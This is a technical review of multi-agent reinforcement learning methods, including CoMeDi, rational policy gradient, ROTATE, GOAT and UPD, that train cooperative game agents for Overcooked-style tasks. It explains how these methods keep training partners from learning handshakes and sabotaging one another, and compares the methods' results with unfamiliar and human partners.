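Both cooks in the standard Overcooked kitchens see everything, so a training program has no hidden information to reimagine. An agent can still tell whether its partner is a copy of itself. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) describes an agent that starts by leaving a plate in an odd place. A copy of the agent picks the plate up, and the two go on to cook normally. Any other partner ignores it, and the agent then sabotages the game. This signal, which the researchers call a handshake, barely lowers the agent's score in self-play.

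CoMeDi trains agents one after another. Each new agent learns to score badly with whichever earlier agent it works best with, but it also practises in "mixed-play" episodes. For a random number of steps, the players' actions come from a mixture of self-play and play with the earlier agent. The episode then switches to pure self-play without notice, and only this second part counts towards training. The agent therefore often starts the second part after the handshake it uses to recognise a copy of itself has failed, even though its partner is now a copy. If it sabotages the task at that point, the pair delivers fewer soups and the agent's own reward falls.

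The full objective is

V(σ, σ) − α · V(σ, μ) + β · M(σ, μ)

where M is the reward from the second part of mixed-play, and α and β are weights. Sarkar and colleagues tested different values of β in a game with two players on a line of five spaces. Both have to move every turn, and they score by landing on the same space. If either steps off the line, the game ends with a large penalty.

With β = 0, a player stepped off in 16% of games between the new agent and the earlier one. The new agent also scored only 1.62 out of 2 with a copy of itself, because it made poor moves for the sake of the handshake. With β = 0.5, no player stepped off, and the agent scored the full 2 with its copy. With β = 1, the agent moved exactly as the earlier agent did in 24% of games, which made it less useful as a new kind of partner.

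Sarkar and colleagues then had 25 people play in the Coordination Ring kitchen. An ego agent built from CoMeDi partners scored 3.68 on average, compared with 2.48 for one built from partners trained without mixed-play and 2.08 for a plain self-play agent (p < .001 for CoMeDi against each). People averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner. The two partner pools differed only in whether they trained with mixed-play, so this is fairly direct evidence that sabotage among training partners makes an agent worse with people. However, the ego agent learned partly by imitating the pool and may have copied the handshakes themselves.

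*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) presents XPM-Sim, a method that gets a similar effect with less play. It uses a model of the game's rules to start simulated self-play from any situation that the agent has reached with another partner. XPM-Sim can use every such situation in a mixed episode as a starting point, whereas CoMeDi gets only one per episode.

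One experiment compared methods in a simple task where two moving dots have to meet at one of four landmarks, and an episode ends at once if either dot leaves the area. Each method produced eight agents. When agents from the same method played with one another, they sabotaged 59% of episodes under LIPO (which has no protection against sabotage), 9% under CoMeDi and 1.1% under XPM-Sim. However, XPM-Sim's agents scored lower than CoMeDi's when paired with copies of themselves (21.5 against 30.7).

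For Overcooked, Loo and colleagues trained a neural network to predict what happens in the kitchen and used it as the model. The resulting agents served an average of 12.4 soups when paired with copies of themselves and 0.4 when paired with one another. The researchers treat this gap as a sign that the agents are diverse. They measured sabotage only in the task with the dots, because sabotage is hard to define in a more complex game.

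Sabotage may well explain some of the gap. In Cramped Room, the agents served 10.2 soups with copies of themselves and 0.4 with one another, yet Gessler and colleagues' separately trained agents lost almost nothing with unfamiliar partners in that kitchen. But ego agents trained with the LIPO and CoMeDi pools served more than six soups there with XPM-Sim-style partners they had never met, so those partners cooperated with at least some unfamiliar agents.

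It is also unclear how much the sabotage mattered to the ego agents. Across five kitchens and held-out partners from all three methods, the ego agent trained with LIPO's partners served 5.7 soups, compared with 5.1 for CoMeDi's and 5.8 for the new method's. The three also did about equally well in a trial with 40 people. These results are hard to reconcile with the large gap that Sarkar and colleagues found, perhaps because these ego agents learned by playing with their partners and so could learn to pass a handshake instead of copying it.

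### Sabotage without a handshake

*JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for training agents to work with unfamiliar teammates, still lists CoMeDi among the methods for avoiding sabotage. Lauffer and colleagues argue that hiding the partner's identity cannot be enough, and give a one-move game as a counterexample:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a designer wants two different pairs of players. The natural solution is for one pair to play A and C and the other to play B and E. Each pair earns 1, and if they swap partners they earn 0. But the player who plays C could switch to D, which would earn 0.9 with its own partner and −1 with the player who plays B.

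If the objective is the pairs' own scores minus λ times the scores after swapping partners, this switch changes the total from 2 to 1.9 + λ, which is an increase whenever λ is above 0.1. But D scores lower than C against both A and B, so a player maximizing reward would never choose D.

An agent that plays D needs no handshake, because it does the same thing with every partner. In a one-move game, mixed-play only adds weight to self-play. Enough extra weight would make D unprofitable, but it would also weaken the incentive to be different, as happened on the line of five spaces when β was 1.

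### Keeping the adversary rational

Lauffer and colleagues instead forbid moves such as D directly. Their rationality-preserving policy optimisation lets the adversary pursue any objective O, on one condition:

maximise O(σ, π) subject to σ ∈ BR(π′) for some policy π′

BR(π′) is the set of best responses to some policy π′, which may differ from the victim's actual policy π. In a zero-sum game the condition changes nothing, because the policy that hurts the victim most is already a best response to π.

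An adversary that is required to be rational can still be aggressive. In the game of chicken, the worst result for both players comes when neither gives way. An adversary that never gives way is rational because that is the best response to a player who always gives way. The victim therefore learns to give way every time, even though it could have gained by standing firm against a timid partner.

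The condition also has a loophole if read literally. If one cook blocks the plates for the whole episode, every policy the other cook could follow earns zero, so every policy is a best response, including one that also blocks the plates. To close the loophole, π′ has to be a policy the other player could sensibly follow.

Checking the condition for a neural network would be impractical, so the researchers developed a training method, Rational Policy Gradient, that pushes the adversary towards meeting it. Each adversary gets a private training partner called a manipulator and earns reward by playing well with it. The manipulator earns reward according to the objective O, such as a low score for the victim. It never plays with the victim, so it can influence the result only by changing what the adversary learns.

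In the first matrix game, a victim might always play A. The manipulator plays B with the adversary, so the adversary earns 0 for C, 1 for D and −1 for E, and learns to play D. When the adversary plays D with the victim, both earn 0, and the victim can improve by playing B more often. The manipulator cannot teach the adversary to play E, because E earns the adversary −1 whatever the manipulator does.

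To learn what to teach, the manipulator has to predict how its own play will change the adversary. Let θ be the adversary's network weights and m the manipulator's. Each round computes

θ′ = θ + a · ∇_θ V(θ, m)

m ← m + b · ∇_m O(θ′)

where a and b are step sizes. The first line works out what the adversary would learn from one round with the manipulator. The second measures the objective after that learning and adjusts the manipulator to improve it. Since θ′ depends on m, the second gradient passes through the adversary's own learning step, which means taking a gradient of a gradient. Researchers call this general technique opponent shaping. Once training ends, they discard the manipulators.

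In the first line, the manipulator can also look several learning steps ahead. In the first matrix game, it can then anticipate how the victim will react, and the victim settles on the even mixture. Lauffer and colleagues found the same in rock-paper-scissors, where the players kept cycling between moves unless the manipulator looked far enough ahead.

An adversary that has practised only with its manipulator may play badly with the victim because the victim is unfamiliar. A manipulator could exploit this to lower the score without teaching any coherent strategy. Lauffer and colleagues therefore add partner-play, in which the adversary spends a small part of its training cooperating with the agents it will later face. They found that a partner-play weight of 0.05 to 0.1 was better for producing different strategies, and 0.1 to 0.2 for robust ones. If the weight is too high, the manipulator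 loses its influence.

### What happened in the kitchen

Lauffer and colleagues applied their method to adversarial diversity and called the result AD-RPG. It trains two agents to score well with copies and badly with each other, but each has to learn from its own manipulator. In Cramped Room, they compared it with plain adversarial diversity and with CoMeDi:

| Method | Reward with copies | Reward with each other |
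|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Plain adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

Agents from the first two methods stood in front of the plate dispenser so their partner could not finish a dish. The AD-RPG agents had the same incentive to be incompatible but still earned full reward together. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen offers very little real variety. Partner-play may also have helped, since the two agents had practised together a little.

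AD-RPG did find different strategies in STORM, a game with real alternatives. Two players collect green and red coins and earn a reward if their colours match when they meet. The AD-RPG agents chose opposite colours. When they played together and noticed the mismatch, each picked up a matching coin and still earned part of the reward. CoMeDi's agents drove their joint reward to zero. When the researchers added a corner square that reduced both players' reward by 0.1 for every step someone stood on it, CoMeDi's agents learned to use it against each other, while the AD-RPG agents avoided it.

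To test robustness, the researchers trained agents five times with each of four methods: AD-RPG, plain adversarial diversity, self-play with low randomness, and self-play with high randomness. Every pair of agents then played 1,000 games together. In Cramped Room and Forced Coordination, self-play agents usually did well with partners trained by the same method but often scored close to zero with others. In Forced Coordination, even low-randomness and high-randomness self-play agents could not work together.

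In Forced Coordination, AD-RPG agents did almost perfectly with any partner when they picked up the onions. They did less well when passing them, because many partners accepted onions in only one way. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, AD-RPG agents from separate runs worked together much better than self-play agents, though not perfectly. Lauffer and colleagues describe the results in small versions of Hanabi as comparable to or stronger than those of the other methods.

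The pairings show a large gain with unfamiliar partners that are mostly competent, and in Cramped Room this gain came with no loss of reward when agents were paired with copies of themselves. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the rational adversaries, because an AD-RPG agent trains with both a manipulator and, through partner-play, another agent, while a self-play agent trains only with itself. A useful comparison would have been two agents trained to cooperate with each other, without manipulators, for the same number of games.

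Self-play agents can also be far more fragile than tests with ordinary strangers suggest. Lauffer and colleagues froze a self-play agent that earned 240 in Cramped Room and trained partners to make it fail. An unrestricted adversary blocked the plates. A rational adversary walked anticlockwise, and the pair earned only 4.6 because the frozen agent relied on its partner moving clockwise and could not adapt. The anticlockwise partner exposes a mistake that the agent could learn to correct.

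### Attacks on hardened agents

The researchers compared several methods of training a robust agent in a version of STORM where players can't see where their partner is. AT-RPG trains the victim against a rational adversary that minimises the victim's reward. PAIRED-RPG instead uses a rational adversary that maximises the victim's regret. It estimates this regret by training a second agent with the same adversary and subtracting the victim's reward from the second agent's. AT and PAIRED are the same methods without the manipulators.

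The researchers then froze each victim and trained new rational adversaries to attack it, either by lowering its reward or by raising its regret.

| Victim's training | Reward at the end of training | Under the regret attack | Under the reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| PAIRED-RPG | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| AT-RPG | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
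| PAIRED | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| AT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

As expected from the first matrix game, the adversary in the bottom row sabotaged every game, and the victim never learned to play. Every victim also earned zero against an unrestricted attacker, which collected no coins, so that attack could not be used to distinguish robust agents from fragile ones.

The self-play and AD-RPG agents both lost most of their reward under the regret attack. AD-RPG had done well in the kitchen, but its robustness elsewhere seems to depend on adapting, and in this version of the game it could not watch its partner and switch colours. The PAIRED-RPG and AT-RPG agents kept much more of their reward. PAIRED-RPG had trained against essentially the same kind of adversary it later faced, so its score of 0.84 is not an independent test of its robustness.

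The reward attack often missed weaknesses that the regret attack found, as its 0.96 against the self-play agent shows. As in Go, a victim that survives an attack may just have faced a weak attacker.

The training rewards are only a rough guide to how these agents would do with rational partners. The self-play agent earned 0.98 with a copy of itself, while the AT-RPG agent earned 0.65 with an adversary trying to hurt it. The 0.33 gap therefore reflects both the harder partner and any loss of skill. AT-RPG earned more under both attacks than it had in training.

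A better estimate would pair all the victims with the same competent partners. The pairings in Overcooked and Hanabi did this for AD-RPG but not for AT-RPG or PAIRED-RPG, the two methods that resisted the regret attack. The reward attack provides some evidence, because an adversary that fails to find a weakness is close to an ordinary good partner, but the evidence is weak because each victim faced its own adversary. Under that attack, the two hardened agents earned 0.88 and 0.85, about a tenth less than self-play's 0.96.

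Lauffer and colleagues name several limitations. Adversarial diversity takes about twice as long as training without it, and AD-RPG takes about three times as long again. Gradients that pass through another agent's learning are noisy, so training needs large batches of games. The method also hasn't been proven to always produce a rational adversary, because the adversary only trains towards a best response and may not reach one.

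### Partners who are not rational

Restricting the adversary also limits the kinds of partners the victim can practise with. A rational adversary can still behave oddly. For example, it could refuse to touch onions, because that is a best response to a partner who insists on fetching every onion and needs only a plate. But the restriction mostly excludes partners who act at random or have never learned to cook, and unskilled partners like these accounted for most of Fictitious Co-Play's gain.

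Lauffer and colleagues paired their agents with other trained agents and with trained attackers. Their results therefore leave open how an agent from this method would do with a clumsy partner. A game from their own appendix suggests that it could do badly:

| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

E is the partner's only rational choice, and Lauffer and colleagues report that the adversary in AT-RPG always plays it. Against E, the victim earns 1 with either A or B, so it has no reason to prefer one. If it settles on B and then meets a partner who always plays C, the two earn nothing. The partner's mistake is small, because they would still have earned 0.9 if the victim had played A.

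An unrestricted adversary would switch between C and D to exploit the victim. The victim does best against this adversary by mixing A and B equally, which guarantees it at least 0.45 on average with any partner. The mixture still earns 1 when the partner plays E. In this game, training against an irrational adversary could therefore protect the agent from a partner's mistakes without lowering its score with rational partners.

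## Searching for the partners an agent handles worst

Lauffer and colleagues allow a training partner only if it is rational. Other researchers consider whether any agent could do well with the partner. They search for partners that cause high regret, meaning that the ego agent earns much less with them than another agent would.

### Why regret is a better target than low reward

Suppose that in Coordination Ring the ego agent earns 190 of a possible 200 points with a clockwise partner and 20 of a possible 200 with an anticlockwise one. A search for the lowest reward would still pick the partner that blocks the serving spot, but the agent has no regret with that partner and can learn nothing from it. A search for the highest regret would pick the anticlockwise partner, with whom the agent could gain up to 180 points by changing its behaviour.

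The idea comes from PAIRED, a method for designing training environments that Dennis, Jaques and colleagues introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). An adversary builds the environment that an agent trains in, such as a maze. The adversary's reward is a second agent's score in the same maze minus the first agent's. If it were rewarded whenever the first agent failed, it could wall off the exit, but with this reward a maze without an exit earns it nothing. As the first agent improves, the adversary has to find harder mazes that the second agent can still solve.

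Methods that search for partners need some extra protection because a partner, unlike a maze, can sabotage one agent and cooperate with another.

### How ROTATE generates partners

*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) alternates between finding high-regret partners and training the ego agent with them. The regret of an ego agent π with partner σ is B(σ) − V(π, σ), where B(σ) is the reward that a best response earns with σ and V(π, σ) is the reward that π earns with σ.

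In each round, ROTATE first freezes the ego agent and trains a new partner from scratch, along with a third agent that learns the best response to that partner. The partner learns to do well with this third agent and badly with the ego agent. ROTATE then adds the partner to a buffer of partners from all earlier rounds and trains the ego agent with partners drawn at random from the buffer.

The buffer guards against forgetting, as the frozen copies in AlphaStar's league did, but ROTATE draws all the stored partners equally often instead of favouring difficult ones. Wang and colleagues worry that favouring the hardest partners would devote training time to partners with whom the agent cannot improve. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, let an adversary set the probability of each partner. They report that their agents were more robust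 than agents trained by self-play and two other methods, including in cooking tasks.

Sometimes an agent can't improve with one partner without doing worse with another. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two agents each pick up one of two objects at the same time, and they succeed only if they pick different ones. One partner always takes the left object and another always takes the right. Suppose success is worth 1 and the ego agent takes the left object with probability x. Its regret is x with the partner who goes left and 1 − x with the partner who goes right. One of these is always at least 1/2, so no agent can do perfectly with both. The minimax-regret policy, which keeps the highest regret with any partner as low as possible, is to toss a coin.

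The example allows only one attempt. If the agent played ten rounds and saw what its partner took, it could toss a coin in the first round and from then on take the object its partner doesn't take. Its total expected regret over the ten rounds would be 1/2. ROTATE's ego agent has a memory so it can adapt this way, but the partners it trains with choose their actions based only on the current state.

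### Keeping the partners competent

A search for regret can still produce a partner that is bad for everyone. Wang and colleagues show this with a game in which the ego agent picks the row, the partner picks the column, and both receive the same reward:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 0 |

If the partner plays X, every agent earns 5 and regret is zero. If the partner plays Y, an agent that chooses B earns 0 when it could have earned 1. A partner trained to maximise regret therefore plays Y, even though every agent would earn more if the partner played X.

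Wang and colleagues' remedy is a bonus for competence, so that the partner maximises

regret(π, σ) + λ · B(σ)

In this game, any λ above 1/4 makes the partner prefer X. For games in general, they prove that a partner that maximises this objective satisfies

B(σ) ≥ (λ · R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

Here R_max is the highest B of any possible partner, and R_min is the lowest reward any partner could force on the ego agent. If R_max is 240 points and R_min is 0, then λ = 1 guarantees that some agent could earn at least 120 points with the partner, and λ = 3 raises this to 180.

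The proof is short. Regret is never negative, so the partner with the highest B scores at least λ · R_max on the objective. A partner that maximises the objective must score at least as much:

regret(π, σ) + λ · B(σ) ≥ λ · R_max

The ego agent earns at least R_min with any partner, so its regret is at most B(σ) − R_min. Putting this into the line above and rearranging gives the bound.

The same small game illustrates a possible drawback of the bonus. An agent that meets only partners who play X has no reason to choose A over B, since both earn 5. Training with a partner who plays Y would have taught it to choose A, which earns one point more than B when the partner plays Y.

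### Competence in the middle of a game

The bound counts reward from the start of an episode, which leaves a loophole. Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef working in a narrow corridor. It cooks well but stops for the rest of the episode if anyone comes too close. An agent that keeps its distance does well with the robot, so B(σ) is high, but once the robot has stopped, nobody can finish a dish. An adversary could learn to stop only in situations that the ego agent causes and the best response never causes, which would raise the ego agent's regret without lowering B(σ).

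ROTATE closes the loophole by also measuring from the middle of episodes. It takes half its starting points from games between the partner and the ego agent, and half from games between the partner and its best response. The partner then maximises

2 · (average regret) + λ₁ · (average B, starting from games with the ego agent) + λ₂ · (average B, starting from games with the best response)

Suppose the ego agent plays until it has come too close to the robot, and the best response then takes over. If the robot has stopped for good, the best response earns nothing either and the λ₁ term falls, which penalizes the partner for refusing to cooperate. CoMeDi's mixed-play also has a partner practise cooperating from awkward positions, but it reaches them by mixing the actions of two agents, so they may not be the positions that the ego agent causes.

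Wang and colleagues prove a similar bound for the new objective. This bound guarantees that a partner is competent on average over the states that come up in training, so the partner could still be useless in a rare one. Both bounds also assume that the partner fully maximises its objective, which a trained network may not do.

They tested whether the change matters in a game of up to five rounds. Two players earn 1 if they both choose heads or both choose tails, and nothing if they differ. Either can also choose sabotage, which costs both players 1 and ends the game. Partners trained for regret from the start of the game, without a competence bonus, were almost certain to choose sabotage in over a third of the 341 possible situations. ROTATE's partners almost never chose it. When the bonus was added only at the start of the game, the average probability of sabotage was still 0.21, even at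 λ = 5. Measuring from the middle of games instead reduced it to zero with λ₁ = 3 and λ₂ = 0.

This requirement differs from Lauffer and colleagues' rule that the partner must be a best response to some agent. ROTATE can produce a partner that is slow or wasteful, and so not a best response to any agent, as long as some agent could still do fairly well with it.

### How ROTATE's agents performed

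Wang and colleagues tested the method in the five standard kitchens and in Level-Based Foraging, a game in which two agents collect apples on a grid. Each task had 9 to 13 held-out partners, drawn from self-play, hand-written rules, and BRDiv, a method that trains agents to be competent but incompatible with one another.

The table compares ROTATE with four of the six other methods, all of which trained for the same number of steps. PAIRED is adapted here to partners, so the partner, its best response and the ego agent learn at the same time. Reward minimisation uses ROTATE's alternating rounds, but its partners only try to lower the ego agent's reward. The foraging scores are percentages of the food eaten.

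| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Fictitious Co-Play | PAIRED | Reward minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 89.5 | 85.8 | 77.9 | 63.8 | 19.0 |
| Cramped Room | 175 | 145 | 129 | 86 | 108 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 252 | 168 | 182 | 186 | 259 |
| Counter Circuit | 83 | 72 | 72 | 75 | 65 |
| Coordination Ring | 116 | 112 | 78 | 102 | 78 |
| Forced Coordination | 107 | 104 | 83 | 51 | 36 |

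The first and last columns give the most useful comparison of regret with low reward. Reward minimisation did worst where the agents depend on each other, in foraging and in Forced Coordination. It did best in Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone. A saboteur can do little harm there, and practice with one teaches the agent to do the whole job itself.

ROTATE's lead over CoMeDi was small in Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. Large failures also don't show up in the averages. With its hardest test partner in Cramped Room, ROTATE's agent earned only 34% of what a best response would have earned, although the other methods earned at most 28%.

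All of these test partners are competent, so the table gives some idea of how the search affects the agent's reward with good partners. CoMeDi trains its partners to differ from one another without targeting the ego agent, and ROTATE scored higher on average in all six tasks. Targeting the agent's weaknesses therefore did not lower its average reward with competent strangers. The result may differ for particular kinds of partner, because CoMeDi did unusually well with self-play partners in Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, while ROTATE's scores were more even across partners. Wang and colleagues did not include a simpler baseline, an agent trained by plain self-play.

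They then tested versions of the method with parts removed, training each version three times. Removing the buffer lowered the score in every task except Asymmetric Advantages, and so did measuring regret only from the start with no competence bonus. Adding the bonus back to the second version narrowed its gap with the full method in four of the six tasks. The five-round sabotage game is therefore stronger evidence than the kitchens for measuring competence in the middle of games.

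Raising λ₁ and λ₂ made the training partners more competent and helpful, so the ego agent earned more with them. In three tasks, high weights also raised its score with unfamiliar partners, but in Counter Circuit, Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination that score was highest at intermediate weights. Partners that are too helpful evidently fail to expose some of the agent's weaknesses.

### What the generated partners were like

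Wang and colleagues watched recordings of the partners from Counter Circuit and found seven ways of working. Some passed onions over the counter, some received them, and others followed a fixed route and made soup alone. None blocked the other cook or hoarded plates.

They also checked for handshakes by making each partner's best response take random actions on an increasing share of steps. An agent that relies on a handshake should stop cooperating abruptly once the random actions spoil the signal. But the average reward in Counter Circuit fell gradually, from 141 with no random actions to 102 when half the steps were random and 16 when all of them were. A few partners could still have used handshakes, since these figures are averages. In foraging, 2 of 30 partners had learned to stand idle despite the competence bonus.

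ROTATE's regret estimates are only as accurate as the best responses it finds. For five of the Counter Circuit partners, the researchers trained new best responses for twice as long. Three of these scored within about 7 points of the originals, but one scored 23 points higher and another 29 points lower. The highest regret in each round was typically 25 to 50 points, so for some partners the error may be nearly as large as the regret itself.

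In most tasks, the highest regret a new partner could cause fell from round to round. Each new partner is trained to attack the latest agent, so this resembles the test that KataGo failed, but ROTATE gives each partner limited training. In Asymmetric Advantages, the measured regret stayed below zero after the eighth round. True regret cannot be negative, which suggests that the partner and its supposed best response had not trained for long enough.

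### GOAT: searching inside a frozen model

ROTATE gives partners an incentive not to sabotage the task. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents GOAT, a method that instead tries to prevent sabotage by limiting what the adversary controls. GOAT starts with a generative model, a network that can imitate many different partners. The adversary chooses which of these partners the ego agent meets but cannot change how they behave.

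The model learned from 100,000 recorded games between agents that an earlier method, MEP, had trained to cooperate in varied ways. Its encoder compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers, called z, and its decoder predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far. After training, any 16 numbers in roughly the right range define a partner, which may combine habits from several of the recorded agents.

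Chaudhary and colleagues then freeze the model. In each round, the adversary picks z, and the decoder plays the resulting partner σ_z. This partner plays one game with a copy of itself and one with the ego agent π. The adversary's reward is

V(σ_z, σ_z) − V(π, σ_z)

The ego agent trains at the same time to do well with the partner. As it adapts, the adversary has to move to other values of z.

The formula replaces the best response with a copy of the partner. This takes much less compute than ROTATE's approach because it doesn't require training a best response, but it can miss useful partners. For example, two copies of a cook that only fetches onions never serve a soup, so the first term is zero and the adversary has no reason to choose this partner. Yet an agent that plated and served the soup could do well with this cook, and an ego agent that failed to do so would have high regret.

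Freezing the model did not exclude every useless partner. Chaudhary and colleagues trained a second version in which the adversary minimised the ego agent's reward. This adversary kept returning to one small region of z, which included a partner that stood in a corner and did not try to cook. The adversary that maximised regret explored more of z, and its ego agent scored higher with a held-out model of human play. The comparison used only one kitchen, but both adversaries searched the same frozen model, so it isolates the effect of the objective.

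### GOAT's trial with people

Chaudhary and colleagues recruited 40 people online to play with GOAT's agent and five other agents. The most informative comparison is with GAMMA, the previous best method, which uses the same kind of generative model but draws z at random. The difference in performance between GOAT and GAMMA is therefore a good measure of what the adversarial search adds.

The trial used two kitchens. In Multi-Strategy Counter, where cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes and have to agree on an ingredient, teams with GOAT's agent scored 38% more than the previous best. In Counter Circuit, GOAT's agent did significantly better than three of the five competitors, but not than GAMMA (p = .349) or the agent trained with MEP's population (p = 1.0). Chaudhary and colleagues suggest all three were close to the best possible score there. The search may therefore help mainly in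 kitchens where partners can differ in more ways.

The strength of the evidence is hard to judge. Each person played one game with each of six agents, so there were about 40 games per agent. Yet the reported p-values for Multi-Strategy Counter go as low as 10⁻¹⁸⁰, which is very unlikely with so few games. The test may have treated units smaller than a game, such as individual time steps, as independent observations. The 38% gain is more informative than the p-values, though it comes from a single kitchen.

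These people presumably tried to cook well, so the trial measures performance with willing human partners. GOAT's agent showed no detectable loss in performance with them in Counter Circuit.

### Partners made from the agent itself

Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, generate partners without training any. Their method, UPD, mixes the ego agent's current policy π with a random policy ρ:

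σ = ε · ρ + (1 − ε) · π

For each candidate partner, UPD picks ε at random between 0 and 1. At ε = 0 the partner is a copy of the ego agent, and at ε = 1 it acts entirely at random. Some candidates also receive a lasting bias that makes ρ favour certain actions, such as moving left or standing still. An earlier method, E3T, uses the same formula, but its designers choose a fixed ε for each kitchen.

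UPD has the agent play ten games with each candidate partner and keeps the candidates whose scores vary most. If the agent always fails or always succeeds with a partner, the variance is low. If scores range from 0 to 100, five games at 0 and five at 100 give a variance of 2,500, while nine at 0 and one at 100 give only 900. High variance is supposed to identify partners with whom the agent sometimes succeeds and could learn to succeed more often. UPD repeats the selection regularly, so the partners change as the agent improves.

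Variance takes less computation to measure than regret because it requires no best response, but it identifies different partners. An agent that always collides with a competent anticlockwise partner has high regret and zero variance, so UPD would discard that partner. Scores can also vary because of luck in the partner's random actions, which the ego agent may be unable to compensate for.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues tested each method with four to nine held-out partners per kitchen. These included incompatible BRDiv agents, planners and cooks that did only part of the job, and partners that acted at random or stood still. The table gives the average reward over all five kitchens and in two of them.

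| Method | All five kitchens | Asymmetric Advantages | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 40.4 | 64.4 | 33.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 45.2 | 68.6 | 50.6 |
| MEP | 67.8 | 136.2 | 48.8 |
| E3T | 76.8 | 127.9 | 41.3 |
| UPD without lasting biases | 85.6 | 159.9 | 44.4 |
| UPD without selection | 90.0 | 164.0 | 45.7 |
| UPD | 94.4 | 181.4 | 48.7 |

UPD had the highest average, although Fictitious Co-Play did slightly better in Forced Coordination. Most of UPD's gain over E3T came from varying the partners. Choosing them at random raised the average from 76.8 to 90.0, and selecting them by variance added another 4.4. About four fifths of that 4.4 came from the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen. In the other kitchens, using many kinds of partners worked about as well as searching for difficult ones.

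The selection behaved sensibly, favouring partners similar to the ego agent in the kitchens that need tight coordination and more random ones in Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages. The biases also shifted during training. Partners that had favoured moving in one direction later favoured the opposite one, possibly because the ego agent had adapted to the first.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also combined the method with randomly generated kitchens and tested it in three layouts. Agents that trained by self-play in random kitchens scored 23.9 on average. Adding random partners raised this to 49.9, and using a version of the variance score to choose kitchens and partners together raised it to 58.9. Varying the kitchens alone was not enough, although earlier work had found that it helped more than varying the partners. Ruhdorfer and colleagues note that training across kitchens works best when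 the generated kitchens resemble the test ones.

In a trial with 12 people and 144 games, UPD's agent scored significantly higher than agents from self-play, MEP and E3T. Participants also found it more adaptive and less frustrating. The sample is small, but each person played with every agent in every kitchen tested, which makes the comparison more reliable. In a 2026 version of the paper, Ruhdorfer and colleagues add tests in Level-Based Foraging and again report that UPD outperforms the competing methods.

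### The assumption that partners are competent

ROTATE and GOAT both assume that partners in deployment will be able and willing to cooperate. In ROTATE, Wang and colleagues made this part of the problem definition and chose their test partners accordingly. GOAT's partners all come from a model of agents that had learned to cook together. The assumption is reasonable for a robot joining a trained crew, but it fits less well with the people in Carroll and colleagues' trial who got in the agent's way to see what would happen.

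Measuring regret in points also directs the search away from weak partners. Suppose the ego agent earns 0 points with a novice when the best possible is 60, and 170 with an expert when the best possible is 240. Its regret is 60 with the novice and 70 with the expert, so the search picks the expert. A competence bonus widens the gap. With λ = 1, the novice scores 120 on ROTATE's objective and the expert 310. Without the bonus, dividing regret by the best possible reward would reverse the order, since the agent loses all of that reward with the novice and under a third with the expert.

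Practice with competent partners may still help an agent cope with mistakes. Wang and colleagues paired their agents with an imitation model of human play, which plays much worse than a self-play agent. With this partner, ROTATE's agent scored between 61% and 87% of what two copies of the model score together, depending on the kitchen. CoMeDi's agent did about as well in four kitchens but scored only 43% in Asymmetric Advantages. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with unskilled partners, scored only 24% in Cramped Room.

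That last figure is surprising given Strouse and colleagues' success with the same method. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also found it weak in Cramped Room, where it scored 44 and plain self-play scored 64. The two groups' results may differ because they implemented the method differently, so these comparisons don't settle whether unskilled partners or competent but difficult ones better prepare an agent to work with people.

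Training with varied partners can also protect an agent from its worst partners, even without a search for its weaknesses. *PopGen* (2026) trains an agent with a population of partners that divide the work differently. In Overcooked, the agent plates and serves when its partner fetches onions, and fetches onions when its partner takes the plate. Its reward with its worst test partner was the highest of the agents compared, while agents from self-play and Fictitious Co-Play got no reward with theirs. The training partners in both of those methods had mostly learned to fetch onions.

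In none of these tests did a partner try to make the finished agent fail. The closest evidence is that regret fell over ROTATE's rounds, but those attackers had to remain cooperative. Ruhdorfer and colleagues did include random and idle test partners, but the reported averages combine them with competent partners. An agent could reach the same average by doing very well alone beside an idle cook and rather badly with a good one.

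## Limiting how far or how often partners may go wrong

ROTATE and GOAT require partners to be competent, which also excludes most of the weak and hostile partners an agent might meet. Another option is to let an adversary do anything but penalise it for behaviour that the real partner would rarely show.

### Charging the adversary for unusual behaviour

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, train agents to be cautious about what their partners might do. An imagined adversary takes the partner's place and tries to lower the agent's reward, but pays a penalty for departing from the real partner's policy. The agent maximises

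V_τ(π, σ) = min_p [ V(π, p) + (1/τ) · KL(p, σ) ]

KL(p, σ) = Σ_b p(b) · ln( p(b) / σ(b) )

Here σ is the real partner's policy and p is the adversary's. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far apart the two policies are. It is zero when they are identical and infinite if the adversary ever takes an action the real partner never takes.

The parameter τ sets how risk-averse the agent is. When τ is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the adversary copies the real partner, and the agent maximises its ordinary average reward. *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026) describes the adversary as less constrained when τ is larger. As τ grows without bound, the agent plans for the worst action its partner has any chance of taking.

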